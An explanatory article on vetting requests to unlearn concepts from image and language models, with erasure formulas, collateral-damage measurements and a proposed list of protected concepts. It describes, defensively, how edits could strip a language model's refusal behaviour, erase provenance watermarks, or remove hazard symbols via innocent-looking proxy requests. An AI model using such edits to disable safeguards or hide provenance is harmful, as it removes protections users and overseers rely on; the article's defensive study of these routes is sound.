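# Filtering edit requests to stop the unlearning of protected concepts in generative models

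## Edit requests to generative models and why some should be refused

A generative model is a program trained on a very large collection of examples to produce pictures, video or text on request. Once trained, it can produce things its owner doesn't want it to, such as naked people, a recognisable actress, or a passable imitation of a living painter's work. Researchers have developed ways to change a trained model so that it no longer produces a given concept, which can be anything the model can depict or describe, such as an object, person, style, group, event or behaviour. This change is called unlearning, or concept erasure, and an edit request is an instruction to carry it out.

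These techniques can remove welcome concepts as well as unwelcome ones. An edit much like one that removes pornography could remove wheelchair users or the radiation warning sign. An edit-request filter checks each request before anyone changes the model, and allows it, refuses it or sends it to a human. Protected concepts are those the provider has decided no request may remove.

### From a prompt to a picture

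Most erasure research concerns text-to-image diffusion models, of which Stable Diffusion is the best known. Such a model has three parts (Xiahou, Qin et al., *Concept Acupuncturist*, 2026). A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A denoiser, guided by the embeddings, turns random noise into a compressed image step by step, and a decoder converts that image into pixels. Early versions of Stable Diffusion typically need tens of steps, often 50, while SDXL-Turbo, a faster descendant, needs one to four.

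The prompt affects the picture through the denoiser's cross-attention layers. For each token embedding *e*, each layer computes a key, k = Wₖe, and a value, v = Wᵥe, where Wₖ and Wᵥ are matrices learned in training. It also computes a query, q, from each patch of the unfinished picture. The layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values into the patch in those proportions. With the prompt "a church beside a lake", the patches where a church is forming draw mostly on the value for "church".

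*CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025), a paper on a fast erasure method, points out that the keys and values depend only on the words, so they are the same at every denoising step, regardless of what the picture looks like so far. This makes Wₖ and Wᵥ a convenient place to intervene, because changing them changes what a word does in every picture the model draws from then on.

Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe in *GEM* that leading open models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a transformer in place of the older denoiser, while much of the erasure literature still targets the older design. Most of the figures below also come from that design. A filter that reads the words of a request should carry over to a new model more easily than an editing method does, because it acts before the model's internals are involved.

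### Why people ask for removals, and what happens to a request

The usual reasons for erasing a concept from a model are to prevent it from generating sexual content, people's likenesses or artists' styles. Grebe and colleagues add legal duties such as the "right to be forgotten". Some artists whose styles are used in the standard tests have a direct stake in erasure. Das Biswas and colleagues, for instance, erase the style of Kelly McKernan, who sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, with other artists in January 2023.

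A provider could instead filter the training data and retrain the model, but retraining a large model is very expensive, and filtering misses some harmful material. Editing the finished model is now very cheap.

Suppose a customer of an online image service sends the request "Van Gogh's style", and the service uses CURE. The software puts the phrase in a forget set. The operator may also fill a retain set with concepts to keep. The text encoder turns both into embeddings, and a standard piece of linear algebra, singular value decomposition, breaks each set into independent directions and measures how much of the set's energy lies along each. A direction with share *r* of the energy then receives the weight

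αr / ((α − 1)r + 1)

where α is a dial for the strength of the erasure. Das Biswas and colleagues set α to 2 for styles and objects and to 5 for nudity. A minor direction with a tenth of the energy gets a weight of about 0.18 at the lower setting and 0.36 at the higher one, so a stronger edit reaches further into the edges of a concept.

From the weighted directions the software builds two operators. F picks out the part of any embedding that lies along the forget directions, and R does the same for the retain directions. The edit multiplies both Wₖ and Wᵥ by

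I − (F − FR)

where I leaves an embedding as it was. Subtracting F removes the unwanted part. The term FR gives back whatever the two sets share, which matters for a prompt like "nude anime" when the operator wants to lose the nudity and keep the anime. The operator saves the new grids and the request is finished. The whole thing takes about two seconds on one graphics card and touches 2.23% of the model.

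The removal in this example is incomplete. Das Biswas and colleagues had GPT-4o label the styles of the generated pictures. It recognised Van Gogh in 95% of the relevant pictures before the edit and in 30% afterwards. Its accuracy on the other artists fell only from 95% to 94%.

Other methods get to a similar place by other routes. In teacher-guided erasure, which Grebe and colleagues build on, the operator keeps a frozen copy of the original model and picks an anchor concept, a harmless stand-in for the erased one. The operator then trains the edited model to respond to the unwanted prompt *c* as the frozen copy responds to the anchor prompt *ĉ*, by minimising the average of

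‖v(x | c) − v*(x | ĉ)‖²

Here x is the partly generated image, v is the edited model's prediction of how the image should change next, and v* is the frozen copy's prediction. After enough training, the edited model produces the anchor when asked for the erased concept. Training can take much longer than a direct edit. Das Biswas and colleagues report about 4,500 seconds for ESD, a well-known fine-tuning method. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) describes a one-shot weight edit that works on both images and video.

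*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and attaches a module that finds the internal signal for a concept and reverses it. Detaching the module restores the original model exactly, whereas a provider that edits the weights can do this only if it has kept an unedited copy. With either method, people prompting the service no longer see the concept, so a provider with a policy on edit requests should also apply it to add-on modules.

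None of these procedures checks whether the concept should be removed. Das Biswas and colleagues also tested CURE on ordinary objects, used only as test cases, from a standard image collection. An image classifier recognised the French horn in 99.6% of pictures before its removal and in none afterwards. Recognition fell from 73.8% to 4.2% for churches and from 98% to 0.8% for parachutes. These results give a provider little reason to expect that a hazard symbol would be harder to remove, even if nobody has published that measurement.

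### A filter on requests is different from a filter on prompts

Many people have asked an image service for something forbidden and received a refusal or a blank square. Unlike a filter for edit requests, that filter controls what users may ask the model to generate, and the model itself stays unchanged.

Some researchers use such a check instead of unlearning. *GUARD* (2025) describes one for language models that requires no retraining. A classifier first decides whether a prompt concerns the material to be forgotten. If it does, the system looks up the original answer, extracts the forbidden words from it and blocks those words, or close equivalents, while the model writes its reply.

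An edit-request filter protects the model's capabilities. It can share techniques with a prompt filter, such as matching a phrase against a list, but the two need nearly opposite lists. A prompt filter should block requests to generate sexual images, while an edit-request filter should usually allow requests to remove the model's ability to generate them. The biohazard sign needs the reverse treatment, because users should be able to generate it but not erase it from the model. A provider that reused its list of banned prompts as its list of protected concepts would therefore block the removal of pornography and allow the removal of safety signs.

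A bad prompt that gets past a filter produces one bad output, and the next prompt gets a fresh check. But a harmful edit that gets through changes the output for every user of that copy of the model until somebody notices and restores it. That may take a while, because a user who asks for a missing concept gets a plausible picture of something else and no error message.

A filter on edit requests can take longer over each decision than controls that run during generation, which add time to every picture. Xiahou and colleagues measured three such controls for suppressing concepts and found that they lengthened generation on SDXL-Turbo by 14.4% to 125.8%, which they convert into an added cost of roughly $110 to $960 per million pictures. Edit requests are presumably far rarer than prompts, so a provider can spend minutes on each, or have someone spend an hour on a doubtful one.

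### Removals that a provider should refuse

A publisher of children's books might ask a hosted service to erase the skull and crossbones, the symbol for poison, because it keeps turning up in pirate scenes. If the service applies the edit to a shared model, a teacher who later asks for a laboratory safety poster gets poison bottles with blank labels or an invented symbol. The publisher's reason is sensible, but the edit is still bad because it removes a warning that other people rely on.

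A request to erase a demographic group does a different kind of damage. Suppose someone asks for the removal of women in headscarves and the software uses "woman" as the anchor. The edited model would then generate a bareheaded woman whenever a user asked for a woman in a headscarf. Teachers, news illustrators and the women themselves could no longer use the service to depict women in headscarves. The pictures would be the same whether the request was motivated by hostility or by a marketing department's idea of what its customers look like.

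Both cases are hypothetical examples of what a filter would be for, and no documented incident of either kind has surfaced. A request can also harm a concept it doesn't name. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* reports that unlearning nudity can suppress the concept "person", and Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, find similar effects on untargeted concepts.

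Edit requests can put a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests at risk. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) distinguishes unlearning from safety training. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or a capability from the model in every context, while safety training leaves the capability in place and teaches the model to use it selectively, depending on how legitimate and harmless a request appears. On this account, declining to help with a weapon is a learned behaviour, so an edit request could in principle target it too.

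An edit request that should be refused can sound reasonable. A company might complain that its customer-service assistant refuses too much and ask for the refusals to be unlearned. Some of these complaints are justified, since models do refuse harmless questions. But a broad edit would remove the justified refusals along with the unnecessary ones, for every user of that copy. Such a request should go to a human, who can ask which refusals the company means. Who is entitled to request a removal is a separate question, since an artist has a claim over her own style that a competitor lacks.

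### What the authors of erasure methods say about misuse

Several people who build these tools mention the problem in the limitations sections or impact statements of their papers.

The most specific warning comes from Das Biswas and colleagues, who write in the 2025 preprint of CURE that the method could be misused to "erase forensic watermarks or provenance signals", the hidden marks that let an investigator establish that a picture came from a model. They report no experiment on this, and it isn't obvious how it would work, since CURE edits the model's response to words and a hidden watermark usually isn't tied to a word. They suggest two possible remedies, mechanisms that preserve provenance and "gated model release protocols", which control who gets the model.

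*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), which presents an erasure method for video models, raises a concern closer to the hazard sign and headscarf examples. According to its impact statement, erasure could be used "to suppress benign or socially important content", or to change a model's behaviour without telling anyone. The paper calls for clear policy definitions, auditing procedures and openness about which concepts a provider restricts. A filter could enforce a written policy on what may be erased, though the statement does not propose such a filter.

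Cassano and colleagues say that SAEmnesia could be misused "to remove safety-related behaviors". Their method is for image models, so they presumably mean safeguards in those models, but the concern extends easily to language models. They also warn that incomplete erasure could create a false sense of security, and they recommend evaluation, auditing and governance.

These impact statements are good evidence that specialists consider harmful removal possible, but poor evidence of how likely it is. Each is only a few sentences long and cites no case, and authors write them partly because conferences expect them. The remedies are also general, and none of the three statements describes a check on the edit request itself.

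No published test of an edit-request filter had been found by October 2026, though one may exist under another name. The idea of filtering edit requests follows from the misuse statements, and its components are familiar from prompt filtering. Nobody seems to have reported how many harmful edit requests such a filter lets through or how many legitimate ones it blocks.

Part of the reason may be how the field pictures an attacker. Xiahou and colleagues explicitly assume that the provider is trusted and wants its model to be both safe and useful, and that adversaries either craft prompts to get forbidden pictures from the model or download it and remove its safeguards. Their assumptions don't include anyone who sends the provider a harmful edit request. Das Biswas and colleagues, like Cassano and colleagues, likewise test robustness by attacking their edited models to see whether an erased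 concept can be brought back, which is the right test if the concept should have been erased.

### Whom such a filter can stop

A filter only works where every edit has to pass through it, as in a hosted editing service. The provider keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own machines, and customers send in requests. A customer can rephrase a refused request or go elsewhere, but cannot edit the model directly.

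An edit-request filter cannot stop someone who has downloaded a model's weights, because that person never has to send a request. Grebe and colleagues make a similar point about safety controls at generation time, which a provider can enforce only through an online interface because users who run a model themselves can switch the controls off. They treat this as a reason to edit the weights instead. Editing the weights also takes little effort, since Cassano, Xiahou and Grebe and their respective colleagues have all published their code, and an edit like CURE's takes seconds.

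That person changes their own copy, so the hosted model stays intact. The damage spreads only if other people use the altered version, perhaps without knowing what is missing from it. If the weights are not already public, the provider can limit this by restricting who may download them, much like the gated release that Das Biswas and colleagues suggest.

The filter can't stop a provider from erasing a historical event from its own model, because the provider also controls the list of protected concepts and can remove the event from it first. The more relevant safeguard is the openness that *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* asks for, which would at least let outsiders find out which concepts the provider has restricted.

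## How erasing one concept damages others that were not named

Suppose the publisher of children's books asks the service to erase pirate flags and never mentions the symbol for poison. Nothing in the request matches a protected concept, so a filter that compares words would let it through. But the edit changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, and a skull and crossbones on a bottle looks much like one on a flag. Whether the model can still draw the poison symbol depends on the edit, and is hard to predict from the wording of the request. This publisher means no harm, but someone else could choose an innocent-looking request for its side effects (a proxy request).

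Collateral damage is the loss of a concept that an edit request did not name. It is easiest to follow in methods that compute the edited weights from a formula.

### Closed-form erasure step by step

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE, a method whose formula researchers still use as a baseline in 2026. UCE edits the cross-attention matrices Wₖ and Wᵥ in the same way, so W can stand for either.

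Let c be the embedding of the requested concept. The unedited model turns it into the output Wc. The operator picks an anchor concept with embedding c* and computes v* = Wc*, the output that the model already gives for the anchor. For an artist's name, Gandikota and colleagues use "art" as the anchor, and for nudity they use an empty prompt. The edit should produce a new matrix W′ that sends c to v* and changes little else. As a least-squares problem, this means choosing the W′ that minimises

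Σ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase and penalises any distance from their anchors. The second runs over the preserve set, the concepts whose outputs the operator wants to keep, and penalises any movement away from the old outputs. Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero and collecting the terms gives the solution directly:

W′ = (Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ Wcⱼcⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

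The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings cover every direction of the embedding space, which a short list can't do. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add one artificial "concept" for each axis of the space. These extra terms, scaled by a number λ, penalize any change to W. With that penalty and no preserve set, UCE reduces to an older method called TIME. Gandikota and colleagues warn that TIME can affect surrounding concepts. For example, an edit that makes the model's doctors female might also make its teachers female.

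### A worked example

The spread to neighbours shows up in the simplest case, with one requested concept, no preserve set and embeddings of length one. The similarities below are invented for illustration. The software minimises

‖W′c − v*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (W′c − v*)cᵀ + λ(W′ − W) = 0. Multiplying on the right by c, and using the fact that cᵀc = 1, yields W′c = (v* + λWc)/(1 + λ). Putting this back into the equation gives the new matrix:

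W′ = W + (v* − Wc)cᵀ/(λ + 1)

Now take any other concept, with embedding p. Its output changes by

W′p − Wp = (v* − Wc) · (c·p)/(1 + λ)

The vector v* − Wc is the full change from the requested concept's old output to the anchor's. Every other concept's output moves in the same direction, by a share of that change that depends on the similarity c·p between its embedding p and the requested concept's embedding c. For example, if c stands for "pirate flag", the poison symbol might have a similarity of 0.9 to it and another warning sign 0.3.

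| Concept | Similarity to the request | Share of the full change, λ = 0.1 | Share of the full change, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate flag (requested) | 1.0 | 91% | 50% |
| Poison symbol | 0.9 | 82% | 45% |
| Other warning sign | 0.3 | 27% | 15% |
| A concept with no overlap | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Raising λ weakens the erasure and the damage in equal proportion, so the poison symbol always moves nine tenths as far as the pirate flag. An operator who wants to spare the poison symbol has to change the optimization problem itself, for instance by adding the symbol to a preserve set. Even then, *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a weighted least-squares compromise leaves some error on the concepts it is meant to keep.

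Li and colleagues use almost the same calculation to measure how exposed a concept is. They compute the update Δ that erases the target with no preserve set, apply it to the embedding of each unnamed concept, and take the squared length of the result, which they call the prior shift. In the example above, the poison symbol's prior shift is 81% of the pirate flag's, and the other warning sign's is 9% of it. The calculation uses only the embeddings and W, so a provider could run it before editing the model.

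Small shifts can also add up over many requests. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them and put the rest in the preserve set. They then used CLIP, an image-and-text model, to score how well the model's pictures matched captions of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. The score was 31.32 before any edit and 30.08 after 100 erasures, but it fell to 21.06 after 500 and 16.79 after all 1,000. By then the model had lost much of its general ability to follow a prompt. A filter that checks each artist's name separately would miss this cumulative damage.

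Two later methods try to make the edit itself more selective. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies W by a rotation instead of adding a correction to it, which leaves the angles between the matrix's columns unchanged. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) leaves W alone and subtracts part of the value vector while the model generates an image. The paper traces the damage to structure that the target shares with its neighbours. For example, the vector for Snoopy also carries the general look of a cartoon character, and the vector for an actor carries the general shape of a face. The method weakens the parts of the target's direction that a small bank of kept concepts also relies on. Both papers report less damage than older methods cause, but still some.

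### Neighbours, subclasses and attributes in real models

A real model has many cross-attention layers and prompts of several tokens, so the shares in the example don't predict what will happen to its pictures. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on pictures directly in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They took 79 everyday objects from COCO, leaving out "person", and grouped them into 11 broader classes such as vehicles and furniture. They then added an optional size, colour and material to each object, with three choices for each attribute. This gave 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, generated four pictures per prompt, and used CLIP and three models that answer questions about images to check what the pictures showed.

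In pictures of concepts that were meant to be kept, CLIP recognised the concept 92% of the time before any edit, 67% after an edit with UCE, and 53% to 58% after edits with the other five methods. The damage was greatest for concepts closest to the target. When Saha and colleagues erased "blue couch", for example, the model could no longer draw a blue chair, whichever method they used.

Erasing a broad concept, by contrast, can leave most of its members intact. After the erasure of "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before. Food and furniture held up nearly as well, but kitchen objects fell from 95% to between 59% and 66%. Since erasing a narrow concept can also damage related ones, the breadth of a request is a poor measure of the breadth of the edit.

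Saha and colleagues also found that attributes moved from the erased object to the object beside it. They prompted the edited models for two objects and attached a colour, size or material to the erased one, as in "a wooden bench and a bird". The bench disappeared and the bird came out wooden. The kept object wrongly took on the attribute in 35% of pictures before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards. This damage could matter for a protected concept even though the concept is still present. For example, a hazard sign could appear in the wrong colour because of what the user put next to it, and a test that only checks whether the picture contains a sign would miss the error.

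Erasing 63 variants of an object one after another ("red couch", "large couch" and so on) removed the object more thoroughly than erasing all 63 at once. A customer who sends narrow requests over several weeks could therefore do more harm than one who requests everything in a single message. The filter would need a record of earlier edits to detect this.

These results seem to conflict with the original test of UCE. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten objects one at a time, without a preserve set, and checked the other nine each time with an image classifier. It recognised them in 78.2% of pictures before the edits and 79.8% afterwards, which suggests the edits did no damage. The choice of objects probably explains the difference. The ten include a fish, a church, a chain saw and a French horn, which have few features in common, whereas COCO contains similar objects such as cars, buses and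 trucks.

A test on deliberately similar objects supports this reading. In *UnHype*, Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) took five groups of look-alikes (dogs, cats, fruits, boats and balls), erased two members of each group and kept three. After UCE, a classifier recognised the erased classes in only 2.9% of pictures, but it recognised the kept ones in only 5.6%, so the edit had largely removed the similar concepts along with its targets. With Wójcik and colleagues' own method, the classifier recognised the kept classes in 83.3% of pictures, but they had to choose the anchors carefully. Mapping the erased cat breeds to "cat" also suppressed the other cat breeds, so they used "animal" instead.

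For a filter, which other concepts a concept resembles therefore matters as much as its name. Hazard symbols in the same black and yellow, or peoples who wear similar dress, may be closer to the look-alikes than to the fish and the chain saw. This is an inference from the damage seen with other concepts, since none of these experiments used hazard symbols or demographic groups.

### Which concepts react most

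*Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that a provider can assume similar concepts suffer most and predict the damage from a table of similarities instead of checking test images.

In one experiment, researchers erased either "nudity" or "garbage truck" from Stable Diffusion and measured the effect on other concepts. For each concept, they generated 200 pictures with the original model and 200 with the edited one, starting both from the same random noise. They used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt, and measured damage as the average drop in score. Erasing "nudity" damaged "naked", "men", "women" and "person" but had little effect on "bamboo" or "garbage truck". Erasing "garbage truck" damaged "boat", "car" and "bus" and left "women" almost unchanged.

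The damage to "person" agrees with the finding in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, and it poses a problem for any filter. Removing nudity makes the model worse at generating images of women, but a filter can't sensibly refuse the request because it is one of the most common and most defensible that a provider receives. The filter can at most flag the request, so that the provider protects the affected concepts during the edit and checks them afterwards.

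Bui and colleagues also compared the outputs of the original and edited models across the CLIP vocabulary, which has 49,408 tokens, many of them meaningless fragments. Removing "nudity" changed the outputs by widely varying amounts. Neutral phrases fell in the middle of the range, and the outputs for words such as "women" and "men" changed more than those for many neutral phrases. A neutral phrase such as "a photo" can therefore survive an edit that damages concepts the provider cares about, so the common shortcut of checking or preserving only that phrase doesn't ensure that the rest of the model is fine.

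On a web page about the same work, Bui and colleagues plot the damage to each concept against the similarity of its text embedding to "nudity". Concepts closer to "nudity" were not consistently damaged more. The empty prompt was the closest plotted concept after "naked", yet it was damaged least. It is a slightly unfair test, because an empty prompt gives CLIP nothing to match a picture against. "A photo" and "president" are a better example, because they are close in the embedding space but reacted differently to the edit.

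Saha and colleagues, however, found that damage rose with embedding similarity. The two results can both be true. Saha and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts and many targets, which makes a general tendency visible. Bui and colleagues looked at single concepts around a single target, which is closer to a filter's task of assessing one request against one protected concept. They also trained their edited models step by step, so their plot does not directly test the closed-form example.

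Other cases also show that guessing from meaning or wording which concepts will be damaged can be unreliable. Upman and colleagues report how much the pictures of several subjects changed after MACE, an older method, erased Snoopy. They measure the change with FID, a distance between two sets of pictures, and took the MACE figures from an earlier evaluation. As one might expect, the change was large for other cartoon characters, at 118 for Mickey Mouse and 112 for SpongeBob. But it was 66 for "legislator" and only 43 for "dog", although Snoopy is a dog. The gap between legislator and dog may mean little, because FID depends partly on how varied a subject's pictures are, but the large change for legislators is still surprising.

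Wójcik and colleagues found the reverse problem, damage caused by a shared word. After their method had removed nudity, harmless prompts for nude lipstick, an eyeshadow palette and a naked mole rat could produce altered pictures. High embedding similarity is therefore a good reason to test the edit on the protected concept, but approving a request because similarity is low is dangerous, since the concept may still be damaged.

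### A hundred erased celebrities and a hundred others

Recognisable people are a convenient test of collateral damage because faces share much of their structure and a program can check who is in an image. Wójcik and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion and measured the effect on 100 others. For each person, they generated 25 images from five prompt templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name, and ran the GIPHY Celebrity Detector on the images.

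After UCE, the detector recognised 33% of the pictures of celebrities who were supposed to stay. The figure was 82% after MACE, which trains small add-on matrices, and 86% after UnHype. UnHype does better because it trains a second network to generate a correction for each prompt, instead of applying one fixed edit to everything. The correction should be close to zero when the prompt is unrelated to the erased people.

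Sun and colleagues ran a similar test, with five pictures per person, and obtained a very different number for UCE.

| Method | Erased celebrities still recognised, Wójcik and colleagues | Others recognised, Wójcik and colleagues | Erased celebrities still recognised, Sun and colleagues | Others recognised, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | not given | not given | 99.2% | 97.5% |
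| UCE (closed form) | 20.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| RECE (closed form) | 24.0% | 37.9% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| MACE (trained add-on) | 3.5% | 81.8% | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| UnHype (correction per prompt) | 0.5% | 86.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure (rotation) | not tested | not tested | 3.4% | 94.4% |

A gap between 33% and 77% for the same method is far too large to come from the number of pictures. The columns for the erased celebrities suggest that it comes from how thoroughly each run erased its targets. For each of the three methods in both tests, the run that erased its targets more thoroughly also did more damage to the others. In Sun and colleagues' test, UCE left most of its targets recognisable and spared most of the others, much as a larger λ does in the worked example. The two groups may also have used different names and settings, so the match with the example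 is only suggestive.

The 33% figure comes from one set-up, so a provider shouldn't read it as a property of UCE. The good scores for UnHype and the rotation method are also tied to their set-ups, and the methods' own inventors reported them. It is safer to conclude that, even when the text of the request is the same, as it is in every row of the table, the method and its settings can decide whether an unnamed person loses a few percent of recognisability or most of it.

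Erasing more people also does more damage to those who were not named. In Sun and colleagues' test, the share of other celebrities that the detector recognised after UCE fell from 91% with 10 people erased to 88% with 50 and 77% with 100. For RECE, it fell from 80% to 36% to 22%.

### Why fine-tuning causes the same damage

Fine-tuning methods use no such formula, but training a model towards an anchor also damages other concepts. Bui and colleagues explain that a model learns its concepts together, and no part of the weights is responsible for just one of them. Weights that help to draw a garbage truck also help to draw a bus, so training that changes them to erase the truck also affects the bus.

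For a single matrix, the connection with the worked example is exact. If training reduces ½‖Wc − v*‖² in steps of size η, each step adds η(v* − Wc)cᵀ to W. The requested concept's output moves by η(v* − Wc), and the output of another concept p moves by c·p times that amount. If the operator trains until the erasure is complete, the steps add up to the closed-form edit with λ = 0, without computing a matrix inverse. A neighbour at similarity 0.9 therefore undergoes 90% of the full change.

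In a whole network, the relevant overlap is roughly that between the two prompts' gradients, which list how much each weight affects the output for each prompt. Two prompts can rely on many of the same weights even when their text embeddings are far apart, because the network uses those weights for shared features such as faces, outlines, metal surfaces or composition. This may partly explain why embedding similarity predicted the damage so badly in Bui and colleagues' experiment, though they did not test this.

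Fine-tuning often does more measured damage to other concepts than UCE's formula does. Gandikota and colleagues compared UCE with a version of the fine-tuning method ESD on their ten objects. Erasing one object with ESD cut recognition of the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2% on average. Erasing the French horn cut it from 75.8% to 49.4%, although none of the others is a musical instrument. Erasing churches removed crosses and tinted windows from the pictures but left the building. A provider that had agreed to remove churches but wanted to protect religious symbols would have reason to worry about that result.

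Inventors have an interest in making rival methods look bad, but independent tests found the same pattern. In Saha and colleagues' test, ESD preserved 54% of the other concepts, compared with 67% for UCE. After erasing 100 celebrities, Sun and colleagues found that the detector recognised the others in 24% of pictures with ESD and 11% with Concept Ablation, another fine-tuning method. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause this much damage to neighbouring concepts, since MACE and UnHype also involve training and did far better on celebrities. Restricting the change, or applying it only when a prompt requires it, helps protect those concepts.

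With a closed-form method, the software can compute the proposed change to W, and the shift it would cause in each protected concept, before saving anything. Fine-tuning has to run before the change exists, so the provider has to train a separate copy of the model, generate pictures of the protected concepts with it, and then decide whether to accept the request.

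## What the list of protected concepts must contain

A trial edit reveals damage only to the concepts that the provider tests. Before a provider can refuse a request or inspect its results, it needs a protected list that records which concepts matter, how people refer to them, and what a correct picture of each looks like.

### Choosing the concepts

*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses a broad definition of a concept that includes the Eiffel Tower, a painter's style, abstract notions such as freedom, and sensitive categories such as violence. Nobody could list every such concept, so a provider should start with the kinds of content whose loss would do the most harm.

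The list should start with warnings and hazards, because people act on them. These include the symbols for poison, radiation and biological hazards, road signs, and emergency exits. The list should also contain medical and emergency content, such as the recovery position, the sign for a defibrillator and the look of a rash on dark skin. Breast examinations belong here too, since an edit to remove nudity could easily damage them.

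The list should also include demographic and religious groups, as well as historical and political events, especially those that a government or company would like people to forget. For a language model, it should include safety behaviour, such as refusing to help build a weapon or telling someone who describes an overdose to call an ambulance.

Anchor concepts are easier to overlook. UCE computes an anchor's output from the model's weights at the time of the edit, so if an earlier edit has damaged "art", the next painter's name will lead to whatever "art" now produces. The provider can take the anchor's output from an unedited copy instead, but it still has to know which anchors its edits use. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared several anchors for the same target. Among those that erased the target well, a closely related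 concept did the least damage. For "English springer", "Clumber spaniel" worked better than "dog" or an empty prompt. With anchors this specific, almost every edit brings in a new one, so the editing software should add it to the list automatically. The provider can still remove Clumber spaniels on request, as long as it finds another anchor first.

### Who is harmed, and who may ask

A concept belongs on the list if removing it from the model would hurt people who have no part in the request and nobody has a legitimate claim to remove it for everyone. If the harm is serious but somebody does have such a claim, the provider should list the concept with written exceptions and have a person decide the hard cases. A concept should be left off the list if its loss would only annoy people.

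Unlearning a concept does more harm when people act on the resulting picture, when they would not notice that it is wrong, and when they cannot easily get a correct one. Anyone who asks for a cartoon character will notice if it is missing, but a laboratory poster with an invented hazard symbol may hang on a wall for years before anyone notices the error.

| Candidate | Who is harmed if it vanishes | Who could legitimately ask for its removal | Decision |
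|---|---|---|---|
| Biohazard sign | Laboratory staff and anyone who learns the sign from a picture | Nobody, for a shared model | Protect |
| Women in headscarves | The women themselves and people who need to depict them | Nobody for the group, though a woman may ask about her own likeness | Protect the group and allow removal of a likeness |
| A massacre of civilians | Descendants, teachers, journalists | A survivor whose face the model reproduces | Protect the event and send requests about faces to a human |
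| Breast examination | Patients and those who teach them | Nobody directly, but many customers may ask to remove nudity | Protect, and allow a nudity edit that leaves it intact |
| Refusal to help with weapons | Possible victims | A customer whose assistant also refuses harmless questions | Protect, and send complaints to a human |
| A living painter's style | Users who enjoy it | The painter | Leave off |

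The second question can be harder to answer than the table suggests. Many Muslims object to pictures of Muhammad, which is a serious reason to remove them. But Persian and Ottoman painters also depicted him, and an edit would take those pictures away from historians and from Muslims who value them. The test can't settle this, but it shows the reviewer whose interests conflict. The reviewer should write down the reason for the decision, because the next request will probably raise the same question. Opinions also change over time, and Xie and colleagues list the changing definitions of sensitive concepts as a practical problem for erasure.

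### Why a list of token numbers fails

A filter that stores the token numbers for each protected concept and refuses any request containing them would work badly, even though the text encoder already turns every prompt into such numbers. A rare word such as "biohazard" may split into pieces like "bio" and "hazard", and neither piece means the whole. A spelling mistake, a hyphen or a translation produces different pieces again.

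One token also appears in many words and phrases. "Stop sign" shares its first word with "bus stop" and "stop motion" and its second with "sign language". Blocking either token would make the filter refuse harmless requests, while blocking only the exact pair would miss "the red octagon at a junction". Some single words also have two meanings. The dataset in *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) has separate entries for "bat" the animal and "bat" the sports equipment, which a filter can't tell apart by token number.

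The numbers are also specific to one text encoder. If the provider switches to a model with a different encoder, the whole list will refer to the wrong words. Each entry should therefore describe a concept in words and pictures, and the software can compute the tokens and embeddings for whichever model is in use.

### Synonyms, and how well the model knows them

Each entry begins with a name and its synonyms. Bui and colleagues used ChatGPT, a thesaurus and an image search to find synonyms for ten everyday objects. They then generated images from each candidate synonym with the unedited Stable Diffusion, and kept the synonym if the object was among an image classifier's top five predictions for more than half of the images.

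Synonyms varied widely in how often the classifier recognized the original concept in their pictures. Its top prediction was "garbage truck" for 83% of the pictures of a "garbage truck" and 98% of those of a "waste collection vehicle", but only 48% of those of a "sanitation truck". It was "French horn" for nearly 100% of the pictures of a "French horn", but only 23% of those of a "German horn". The rule also accepted some terms that aren't synonyms, such as "English cocker spaniel" for "English springer", which is a different breed. A provider that uses this method therefore needs a person to check the accepted terms.

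Bui and colleagues then ran four experiments with several erasure methods. In each experiment, they erased five of the ten objects together and kept the other five. The table shows how often the classifier's top prediction was correct for the kept objects when the prompt used the original name and when it used a synonym.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.0% | 58.5% |
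| After UCE | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| After ESD | 41.2% | 33.4% |
| After Concept Ablation | 44.2% | 46.2% |
| After MACE | 47.4% | 41.4% |
| After AGE, Bui and colleagues' own method | 73.6% | 55.4% |

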